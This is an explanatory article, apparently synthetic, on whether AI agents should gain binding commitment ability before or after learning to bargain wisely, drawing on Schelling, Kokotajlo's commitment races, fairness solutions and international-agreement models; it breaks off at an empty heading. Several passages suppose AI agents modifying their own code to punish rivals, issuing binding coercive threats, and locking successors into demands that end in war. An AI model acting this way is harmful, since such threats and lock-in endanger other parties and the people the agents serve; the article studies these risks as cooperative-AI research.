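# Whether AI agents should be able to make binding commitments before or after they learn to bargain wisely

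## What it means for an AI agent to commit and to bargain wisely

In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it removes or penalises some of its own future options so that it will act as it said it would. Signing a contract is a commitment, and so is burning the bridges behind one's own army. A commitment is credible when the agents it is meant to influence have good reason to believe it.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, can deal with others on behalf of people and companies. Many of these dealings involve a bargaining problem, in which all parties prefer some agreement to conflict but disagree about which agreement. An agent that can credibly bind itself has an advantage in bargaining because others must take its promises and threats seriously, but it can also bind itself to something foolish. So it may matter whether developers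 give agents this ability before or after the agents learn to bargain well. No single paper covers this whole debate, which draws on work on commitment races (contests to commit first that leave everyone worse off), cooperative AI and conflict between AI systems.

### Why an agent might remove its own options

In his classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling set aside the "efficiency" side of bargaining, where the parties look for changes that benefit both, and studied the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would accept $15,000, any price in between suits both better than no sale. But if each knows the other's limit, neither can hold a position, because each knows the other would give way sooner than lose the deal. Schelling concluded that the logic of the situation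 does not determine a price, and that one has to look at tactics.

Schelling's buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000. Claiming that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows it is untrue. The buyer makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total. The buyer would walk away instead, and the seller can see this, so the seller's best remaining move is to accept $16,000. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He drew this idea partly from experience. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his short 1993 memoir, recalls five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it at work all the time.

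The game of Chicken illustrates the same point more crudely. Two drivers race towards each other; whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. In a 1965 passage quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a player who gets up to speed, takes off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver now faces a car that cannot turn. Kahn added that this works only if the other driver is watching and is not throwing out a steering wheel too.

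Schelling had already worked through what happens when the second condition fails. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If two people bargain face to face, the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds its author once signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is already in the post. These demands are incompatible, so the sale is lost even though many prices would have suited both.

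An escape clause meant to guard against mistakes weakens a commitment if the other side can see the clause, as Schelling noted of threats. A commitment influences others only to the extent that the agent cannot take it back. This creates a risk of lock-in, where the agent can no longer revise a choice even if it comes to regret it.

### Kinds of commitment device

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort the devices that hold an agent to its word along three lines:

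- Soft or hard. A soft device changes the agent's incentives, as the buyer's $5,000 forfeit does. A hard device takes options away altogether, like the missing steering wheel.
- Unilateral or multilateral. One agent can set up a unilateral device alone. A multilateral device, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several agents consent.
- Unconditional or conditional. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever happens. The content of a conditional commitment depends on what others do or have committed to.

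The easiest commitments to make are unilateral and unconditional, since an agent only has to do something that is hard to reverse. Dafoe and colleagues think unilateral conditional commitments are much more powerful but usually much harder to construct, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Their example is a compact among US states in which unilateral pledges together have the effect of a joint agreement. Each state pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states pledge the same.

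Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or unreliable. The bet on the house, for example, binds the buyer only if the seller cannot easily reach the third party who holds it. Otherwise, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refuse, in which case the third party would collect nothing from the bet.

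### How an AI agent could bind itself

Software agents have some options that people lack, and the most direct is to let the other side read their code. If a short program makes an agent's decisions, the other side can inspect it instead of relying on the agent's word. Researchers in this field use "program" for an agent's full procedure for bargaining, which may read and respond to the other side's procedure. Anthony DiGiovanni gives a simplified example in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The agent demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart's program would eventually give in, which a human negotiator could only guess about a rival. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree.

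Today's AI agents run on neural networks, and nobody can predict how a network will behave by reading its numerical weights, the way one can by reading a ten-line program. DiGiovanni does not assume that agents can verify each other's source code. He lists interpretability tools, which aim to show what goes on inside a network, as one thing AIs might develop to make their commitments checkable.

Delegation avoids part of this problem. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, mentions AIs that deploy subagents to negotiate, bound to instructions the other side can check. Schelling described the human version, a representative who carries visible instructions that nobody can change in time. An AI might also fine-tune a successor, training it further until it bargains in a particular way. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs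 that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either sees what the other has done, as with Schelling's crossed letters.

Smart contracts are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once a delivery is confirmed. Dafoe and colleagues expect them, together with cryptography and trusted hardware, to support commitments that depend on events in the world and need no central authority to enforce them. A model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, could also support commitments if outsiders can audit it. DiGiovanni suggests including strong norms of impartiality in bargaining in such a document. That would be a partial commitment, constraining how the agent bargains later without fixing what it demands. The developer makes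 this commitment for the agent, which may have no say in it.

These methods differ a lot in strength. Someone who audits a subagent's instructions learns what it has been told to do, but not whether it will do it. A smart contract can seize money the parties have deposited in it but cannot stop an agent from doing harm elsewhere. So agents will probably gain the ability to commit gradually, and some kinds of agent will have one part of that ability well before the other parts.

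### Bargaining problems and collective action problems

In a collective action problem, the parties can all see an outcome that would be better for everyone, but each has a reason not to do its part. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the table compares with Chicken using illustrative payoffs. "Holding back" means cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and swerving in Chicken, while "pressing" means defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and driving straight in Chicken.

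| Game | Both hold back | One presses, the other holds back | Both press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken | 0 each | 1 for the one who presses, −1 for the other | −100 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 5 for the one who presses, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In Chicken, a player who is sure the opponent will press does best to hold back, because −1 is better than −100, so a visible commitment to press wins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pressing is better whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). A commitment to press therefore gains nothing, and an unconditional commitment to cooperate lets the other player get 5 by pressing.

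Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication would not help them, but a conditional commitment would. If one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other player must choose between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so cooperating is the better choice. Schelling describes a similar problem in which a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

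A conditional commitment helps less in a bargaining problem. "I will accept half if and only if you do" is still a demand for half, so it is incompatible with a counterpart's binding demand for 60%. Real negotiations tend to involve both bargaining and trust. Two companies have to agree on a price, and then each has to trust the other to deliver. An agent could be very good at making reliable commitments without knowing which ones to make.

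### Bargaining wisdom

"Bargaining wisdom" is a label of convenience for what such an agent lacks; the literature has no settled term. It has four parts.

An agent needs to know what the others value, and how much. If the seller in Schelling's example instead refused to go below $17,000, a sale at $18,000 without the bet would leave the buyer $2,000 better off and the seller $1,000 better off. With the bet in place, the same sale would cost the buyer $23,000, so the commitment would prevent a deal even though it was fully credible.

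An agent also needs to know which divisions the others consider fair, and reasonable parties can disagree about that even when they know all the facts. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. A's benefit is proportional to its share. B's benefit grows with the square root of its share, so B gains less from each additional portion. An equal split gives A 50%. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two benefits, gives A about 67%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got, gives A about 62%. If A commits to demanding 67% and B commits to demanding half, they both get nothing, even though each asked only for what it considered fair. DiGiovanni warns that even advanced AIs might fail to settle on a single notion of fairness.

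The third part is knowing what each side can do if talks fail. DiGiovanni calls these outside options, and they range from leaving the resource alone to starting a fight. A seller with another offer at $18,000 has no reason to accept $16,000, however firmly the buyer has committed to that price.

Finally, bargaining wisely includes judging when not to commit. Schelling wrote that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. He also warned that a negotiator may commit to a position the other party cannot accept. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can make a few partial commitments early and put off choosing a single program until it has learned more.

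An agent can be wise in this sense without being kind. Dafoe and colleagues observe that understanding a target's weaknesses helps with coercion as well as cooperation.

### The choice of order

The idea of choosing the order in which abilities arrive has a history outside bargaining. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that society probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology, and the idea has since been extended to other kinds of progress. In the broad sense, differential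 development means speeding up protective technologies or abilities relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order.

The simplest view of AI agents treats bargaining wisdom as protective and commitment as dangerous. Both labels can be disputed, since commitment also makes promises possible. DiGiovanni's agenda calls for "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which separates cooperative commitments from other kinds rather than separating commitment from bargaining wisdom.

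The question is whether developers should let agents bind themselves credibly before those agents can bargain wisely, or only afterwards. Some think understanding should come first, because agents that can commit before they understand their counterparts will lock in foolish or aggressive demands. Others think developers should enable commitment without waiting for that understanding. A third group expects agents capable enough to make dangerous commitments to manage the order themselves. A fourth thinks timing matters less than the kind of commitment, and favours designs such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off whatever strategies they started with.

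## The case for understanding first

People who want understanding to come first expect that agents able to make binding commitments will make them too soon, while they still know little about one another. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explained why even an intelligent agent might do this. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, but in September 2020 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about.

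### How a commitment race starts

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, meaning that they ignore how their options came about. If a rival has deliberately arranged for resistance to harm such an agent, the agent treats that harm as it would harm from bad weather and works out what to do next.

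Kokotajlo calls consequentialists "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, and "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating. Reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check. For example, a consequentialist will not hand over its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if that would invite more bullying later. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes can be too high, or reputation too weak, for this to work.

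When two agents that can make binding commitments meet, whichever commits first has a large advantage, because the other will adjust. A potential victim of a threat also has reason to hurry, because it can deter the threat by binding itself never to give in, but only if it does so before the threat is in place. Clock time is only a rough guide to who is first, because an agent can yield only to commitments it has learned about. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, and wants the other to learn of its commitment in time to give way.

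An agent that stops to study its rivals may therefore find that they have already committed. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this risk against the benefits of learning more, but he claims that the race makes them commit much sooner than would be best for them as a group. He compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or ending the game and taking the larger part of it. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would rather stop one move before the other does, and by that reasoning the first player stops at once. Kokotajlo considers it particularly dangerous for agents to adopt updatelessness (acting on the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts), because this is like making many commitments at once.

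Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten her parents: "I'll hold my breath until you give me ..." He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have credibly committed to anything she liked. She could think of a threat long before she could judge whether it was a good idea, and her parents were safe only because she could not bind herself to it. Similarly, when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not actually commit to anything. Asked later what would have gone wrong, he had no clear example, but said the problem had made him more sceptical even of commitments that seem good.

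### Two reasonable ideas of fairness

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while, and each then tries to protect itself by modifying itself to punish heavily anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war. Kokotajlo adds that if one of them shared human values, people might wish they had built an AI that cared only about paperclips. Presumably this is because the enemies of an AI with human values would have reason to attack the things humans value.

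A small example shows how much these two ideas of fairness can differ. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree how to share 100 hours on a computing cluster, and neither can use it until they do. Alice gains one point from each hour. Bob gains 1.25 points from each hour but has only 40 hours of work to run, so he can gain at most 50 points. If Alice gains x points and Bob gains y, they can reach any outcome where x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 50, and y ≤ 125 − 1.25x.

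*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term "disagreement point", written (d₁, d₂), for what the parties get if talks fail. Here it is (0, 0), and the two solutions take this form:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of gains, (x − d₁)(y − d₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which (x − d₁)/(y − d₂) equals (x\* − d₁)/(y\* − d₂), where x\* and y\* are the most each party could get.

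The Nash solution maximizes the product xy. With Bob at his maximum of 50, the product grows as Alice gets more hours, until she has 60. After that, Bob loses 1.25 points for each point Alice gains and the product falls, so the solution is (60, 50). For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best possible gains are 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob, so x must be twice y. Substituting x = 2y into y = 125 − 1.25x gives y ≈ 35.7 and x ≈ 71.4.

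| Solution | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Benefits (Alice, Bob) | Product | Fraction of best possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 60 | 40 | (60, 50) | 3,000 | Alice 60%, Bob 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.4 | 28.6 | (71.4, 35.7) | 2,551 | 71.4% each |

Bob can defend the Nash solution by pointing out that he is asking for less than half the hours and gets more out of each one than Alice does. Alice can reply that the Nash solution gives Bob all the hours he can use, while she gets only 60% of what she could. If Alice binds herself to 71.4 hours and Bob binds himself to 40, they have claimed 111.4 hours when only 100 are available, and the cluster sits idle. Alice would have got 60 points by accepting Bob's idea of fairness, and Bob would have got 35.7 by accepting hers.

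The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ in principle. The Nash solution rests partly on the assumption economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing outcomes nobody would have picked should not change the choice. If Alice had only 60 hours of work to run, both solutions would give (60, 50). Being able to use more than 60 hours raises her share under Kalai–Smorodinsky but doesn't change it under Nash.

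Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected this assumption because it can leave a party worse off when the range of possible agreements grows. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) includes an example in which the Nash solution first gives each party 0.7, then gives one 0.8 and the other 0.65 after more agreements become possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the assumption with one designed to prevent this.

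Both views are defensible, so an agent that has carefully worked out one may easily mistake the other for aggression. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports a small version of this in experiments with learning agents. In one game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, the larger total, and the other gives them 2 each, which is more equal. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. Pairs trained on the same measure of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, while pairs trained on different measures did much worse. In a second game, where the players collect coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different impartial standard for a refusal to cooperate, and punished it.

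The researchers assumed that each agent fully knew the other's rewards, so understanding what others value was not enough for cooperation in these games. The agents also needed to recognise an unfamiliar idea of fairness. When Stastny and colleagues gave agents several standards to switch between, cooperation improved a lot, and in the game with two options it failed only when the agents had no standard in common. The games were simple and the researchers wrote the standards by hand, but the results support the idea that agents should learn about each other's notions of fairness before binding themselves to their own.

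### Committing before anyone can check

Agents can also clash without disagreeing about fairness. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can verify what the other has done. If only one AI did this, it could hope to get its 60% and leave the other 40%. When both do it, neither successor can back down by the time the conflict is visible.

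One remedy is for each AI to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always work. The exception raises Schelling's problem of the visible escape clause, since an AI might expect others to make high demands if they see that it will back down, and so might keep its own demand unconditional.

Kokotajlo gave a related answer to a reader who suggested making every commitment conditional on the information available. He replied that the agent still has to decide which exceptions to include, and it may not think of all the right ones for a very long time. While it is thinking, it may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does. If it is a coward, it will include an exception for that rival, which amounts to giving in.

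The 60% case supports waiting, but it is less relevant to the kind of understanding this view has in mind. The AIs might know each other's values perfectly and still make incompatible commitments, because neither has learned of the other's commitment. Faster verification would help them more than a better understanding of fairness would. They do lack one part of bargaining wisdom, the judgement not to bind themselves while they cannot see what the other is doing.

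### Objections to the race

Kokotajlo argues that an intelligent agent could make commitments like these even though a human reader can see the bad outcome coming, because the pressure to commit early affects how much the agent knows when it commits. An AI that would eventually become wiser than any human may commit before then, when it may not be as smart as we are in the ways that matter. Even an AI already wiser than us could make a mistake that nobody has anticipated.

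Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, and ask why AI should be different. Kokotajlo thinks devastating commitments would be much easier for an AI, which could just alter its own code, while humans can hardly bind themselves this way at all. He also expects AIs to find it easier to make commitments credible, and thinks some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because they might not believe that other powerful agents are watching for weakness. Humans also do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government, and he wants AI to be less likely to do so than people are.

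The point about altering code is weaker for today's AI agents than it sounds. Rivals cannot read a neural network's weights to check whether it has bound itself, so an agent might make a commitment it cannot prove. It would then risk a clash with little hope of benefiting from the commitment.

A third objection is that an AI gullible enough to commit before others do would fall for many other "act now before it's too late" arguments, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection seems weak, since an agent can be excellent at one kind of problem and poor at another.

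One reader argued that an agent able to enforce its own commitments would be far more reluctant to make them. On this view, agents compete on knowledge rather than speed, and the better-informed agent should usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge was part of the competition but denied that more knowledge always brings more power. If an agent that knows nothing commits to war unless its rival accepts a plan that favours the agent, a better-informed rival can see exactly what the agent has committed to and, if cowardly, will accept the plan. Because ignorance can be an advantage, an agent may choose not to wait and learn even when doing so would benefit everyone.

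### Delay and lock-in

An agent that waits too long to make a commitment can still make one later, with whatever it has learned in the meantime, but an agent that commits too early may be unable to undo it. This gives some support to the case for waiting. Similarly, developers who withhold the ability to commit now can grant it next year, but if they grant it now and regret it, they can only prevent new commitments.

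The computing cluster shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that if Alice waits, Bob always binds himself to 40 hours and she takes the remaining 60. If she binds herself to 71.4 hours at once, she gets all of them if Bob has not yet committed and nothing if he has. She loses at most 11.4 points by waiting, but 60 in a clash. Committing at once makes sense only if she is more than 84% sure that Bob has not yet committed (60 divided by 71.4). Bob gets 50 points by committing first and 35.7 by waiting, so he needs to be more than 71% sure that he is first.

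An agent must be very confident of being first for committing to make sense, but two overconfident agents could both be that confident. If Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of being first, they both commit and both get nothing. In his model of AI bargaining, DiGiovanni does not assume that agents will have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments.

Alice loses little by waiting because Bob has no use for more than 40 hours. Against a rival who would take 95 hours if given the chance, waiting would leave her with 5 points, and committing to 71.4 hours would be worth trying even with an 8% chance of being first. So delay does differ from lock-in, but how much that difference should count depends on what others can do while an agent waits.

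Delay can also be irreversible, because some deals that benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty. Two companies that do not know which of them will come out ahead might both agree to share the winnings, but once they know, the winner has no reason to sign. This counts against a view that *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) describes as widely held, that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after a possible intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress.

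### Questions with no checkable answer

An agent that waits will not necessarily become wise. DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that some of the questions it needs to work out have no clearly checkable answer. He uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what a catastrophic mistake would be, but where nobody can objectively verify that one view is more correct than another. His examples include the standards for rational belief, theories of how to make decisions, and what counts as good reflection.

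DiGiovanni imagines two copies of an aligned AI that is as capable as possible wherever objective feedback exists. They decide to act on the most reasonable decision theory and beliefs, but find that they cannot say what makes a theory or belief reasonable. One suggests having copies of themselves reflect on the question, but they are already doing this because the humans handed the question to them. They then plan to idealise the views found in records of their developers' thinking, but one of them asks what "idealise" means.

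Developers can train an AI to be good at programming by checking whether its programs work. They have no comparable check for decision theory, and an AI's skill at programming may be a poor guide to how it will approach questions in that field. The first AIs that people trust with these questions will start with some attitude towards them, and that attitude will shape how later AIs think. Further reflection may not correct a bad start, because the AIs will judge their reflection by standards they acquired early on. This is why DiGiovanni thinks humans cannot leave all of the work on decision theory to later AIs.

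Even a commitment to be wise can go wrong. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" using its current hypotheses and rules for assigning probabilities before seeing evidence. Later it rejects the idea that rational belief works this way, but its commitment still binds it to the old view.

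Humans can build similar mistakes into AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who, to prevent misalignment, strictly forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of the agent's original goals and do less harm. The developers could have avoided this by allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human, but they might never have thought of their safety rule as a bargaining commitment.

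This is a good reason to be wary of lock-in, but it also makes "understanding first" harder to apply. There seems to be no way to check whether the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fairer, so developers could not wait until an agent had got the answer right. They could test whether the agent recognises that others hold a different view and can predict what they will accept. That takes less wisdom than knowing which solution is fairer, but it would have been enough to warn Alice and Bob.

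### Which premises carry the argument

Kokotajlo asked for much more thought about preventing disastrous commitments, but he did not say they were the default outcome, and his post does not propose an order in which AIs should gain abilities. The argument from commitment races to a rule that understanding should come first needs several premises, and critics can dispute each of them.

For a race to commit first to be dangerous, enough agents have to yield to commitments that others have already made. If agents refused bad deals no matter who had moved first, nobody would gain by racing. The agents also need to be roughly matched in strength, and Kokotajlo accepted that power on Earth might be too unequal for this kind of bargaining to matter much. Commitments also have to be hard to undo and slow to verify, because agents that could see each other's commitments immediately would be less likely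 to make incompatible ones.

The argument also assumes that agents will use what they learn to make their demands more compatible, but they may not. An agent that discovers its counterpart is easily frightened may demand more. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, an agent that understood two standards of fairness and was open to both was more likely to reach a deal, but it ended up following whichever standard an inflexible partner insisted on.

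The most demanding premise is that the delay applies to everyone. If all agents wait, they can all learn before they commit. If one developer delays its agent's ability to make commitments while others do not, that agent may understand its rivals very well but be unable to resist them. It would be like the well-informed coward in Kokotajlo's reply, who sees exactly what the other side has committed to and goes along with it.

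## The case for enabling commitment early

If developers withhold the ability to make binding commitments until their agents bargain wisely, in the meantime the agents will be unable to make promises that others can rely on. The arguments against waiting come from separate literatures, and none of the writers who make them proposes letting AI agents bind themselves however they like.

### Failures that understanding cannot fix

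Two parties can know everything relevant about each other and still fail to cooperate because they cannot make binding promises. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would let the others pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't. Dafoe and colleagues see the same problem throughout commerce, where credit cards and consumer protection laws partly make up for it. They also draw on political science, where *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) linked several kinds of war to states' inability to bind themselves to agreements.

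Agents that can't make binding commitments can miss out on large gains. Suppose a buyer's AI agent wants a custom part that would cost a supplier $60,000 to make. The part is worth $100,000 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. If the supplier makes it first and they haggle afterwards, the $60,000 is already spent, and an even split of the part's value would give the supplier only $50,000. The supplier's agent foresees this and declines, and understanding the buyer better would only make it more certain to refuse. The two sides lose a $40,000 gain. If they could agree on a binding price of $80,000 in advance, each would come out $20,000 ahead.

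The supplier refuses because the buyer's position will improve once the part exists. The political scientist Dustin Tingley describes the general problem that someone who expects to gain bargaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use it. The more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful option now.

The two companies could instead sign an ordinary contract. Where courts work well and people have time to sign, the parties lose little if their agents can't make binding commitments themselves. They lose more when agents make thousands of small deals too quickly for anyone to sign them, or when no single court has authority over all the parties.

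Stronger commitment can also make agreements harder to reach. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly all cooperation between states begins with a bargaining problem and only then becomes an enforcement problem. In his model, states first hold out against each other over the terms, then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the terms they settled on. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, so the agreement is easier to enforce. But good terms are also worth more, so each side bargains harder and they take longer to agree.

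For example, suppose two agents could share 100 points a month, and one of them is offered 50. It believes that holding out for a month, during which both get nothing, would raise its share to 60. If the arrangement would end after three months anyway, holding out brings in 120 points instead of 150. If it would run for two years, holding out brings in 1,380 instead of 1,200. The other agent can make the same calculation, and then both hold out.

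One answer is to start with short agreements. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) modelled states that do not know how the gains from an agreement will be divided. They can sign for a fixed term and renegotiate once they have seen how the agreement works. Her follow-up, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a related prediction on a random sample of international agreements and found that states use fixed terms more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk. But Forethought notes that parties who know a deal will soon expire may race for the best position from which to renegotiate it.

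### Do gains in coercion cancel out?

An agent that can make binding promises can usually make binding threats too. Dafoe and colleagues accept this but still propose, as a baseline, that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. They think the benefits to those who cooperate will often outweigh the harm to people left out.

Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons still win about as often against each other. Gains in cooperation build on each other, because everyone benefits from partners who cooperate well. They also appeal to history, in which larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, from cells forming organisms to tribes forming cities and states.

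The argument that threats cancel out works well enough for threats that only transfer wealth. If A can extort 10 from B and B can extort 10 from A, neither comes out ahead. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fits this case best. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because the leaders who have them are much less aggressive towards each other.

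That comparison is less reassuring for agents that can bind themselves. A leader can hold back in a crisis only if backing down is still an option, and a commitment may remove that option. Carrying out a threat also hurts both sides, so those losses add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a threat succeeds 19 times out of 20, transferring 10 from the target to the agent that made it. In the remaining case, the target has already bound itself to refuse, so the agent carries out the threat and each side loses 100. If two agents each threaten the other once, the transfers cancel on average, but each agent can expect to lose 10 from threats that are carried out.

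Cancelling also requires both sides to improve at about the same time. A chess player who takes lessons a year early will win more games that year, but the rival can catch up. In bargaining, a head start may last much longer. If A gains the ability to commit a year before B, it can bind itself to demand 70% of their joint profits for the next ten years. By the time B can commit, it can only accept the remaining 30% or get nothing.

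The claim about coercion fails for destructive threats and for agents that gain the ability at different times. The broader hypothesis is easier to defend because Dafoe and colleagues limited it to widely shared gains. Supporters of early commitment can add that cautious developers make the timing more uneven by waiting, since less cautious ones will go ahead without them.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether multilateral devices, such as contracts, favour cooperation over coercion more than unilateral ones do. This seems plausible because a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, although a strong party can sometimes get that consent with a threat. In the supplier example, a contract would be enough to save the deal without giving either agent the power to issue binding demands.

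### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Deals that depend on shared uncertainty are a kind of insurance, and new information can prevent them. Economists call a version of this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who can trade claims on next year's corn but cannot change the size of the crop. Anyone who secretly learned next year's weather could profit by trading, but a public forecast would be worth nothing to the community. If people face different risks, a public forecast can leave them worse off, because it arrives before they have insured one another.

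Forethought applies this logic to the period before a possible intelligence explosion. In its main example, the US and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble, yet an even split would give each 5,000.

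A smaller example shows how the chance to make such a deal can disappear. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, are competing for a winner-take-all prize of 100, and each company's benefit is the square root of what it receives. Getting 50 for sure is worth about 7.1 to either company, while an even chance of 100 is worth only 5 on average, so both would agree today to split the prize. The table shows what happens as Ash pulls ahead.

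| Ash's chance of winning | Least Ash would accept | Least Birch would accept | Left over to bargain about | Would Ash accept 50? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 | Yes |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 | No |
| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 | No |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

Ash stops accepting an even split once its chance of winning passes about 71%. In Forethought's example, where both sides are more risk-averse, this happens at about 92%. Some deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, but it gets more lopsided as the outcome becomes more certain.

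Waiting shrinks the gain on average even when one side is already ahead. Suppose Ash has an 80% chance, and next month's news will move it to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. The gain would be either 9.5 or 45.5, an average of 27.5, compared with 32 today. Forethought proves the same result for its own example.

This reasoning assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If Ash and Birch are each 75% confident of winning, each wants at least 56 and no split will satisfy both. They need to understand each other's prospects well enough to agree on the odds, but not so well that they know who will win. Even when they agree on the odds, the side that expects to grow stronger may resist a deal that is hard to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state in this position gives something up when it accepts a treaty with high exit costs.

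What the parties don't know also matters. In a 1998 model by Na and Shin, three countries negotiate over cutting pollution. If they negotiate before learning which of them will benefit most, all three join the agreement, but if they learn first, at least one always stays out. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extends the model to more countries and other kinds of uncertainty. Agreeing first still gives better results on average when the countries don't know how the benefits will be divided. But if they don't know the size of the benefits, which are the same for every country, they do better by learning it before deciding how much to cut. If there are at least ten countries and they can compensate one another, learning first is better even when the unknown is how the benefits will be divided.

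Finus and Pintassilgo also considered countries that join an agreement early but decide how much to cut emissions after learning more. This worked best when the countries were unsure how the costs would be divided and could not compensate one another. AI agents might similarly bind themselves early to share their gains but decide later how to act.

#### Making the winner pay

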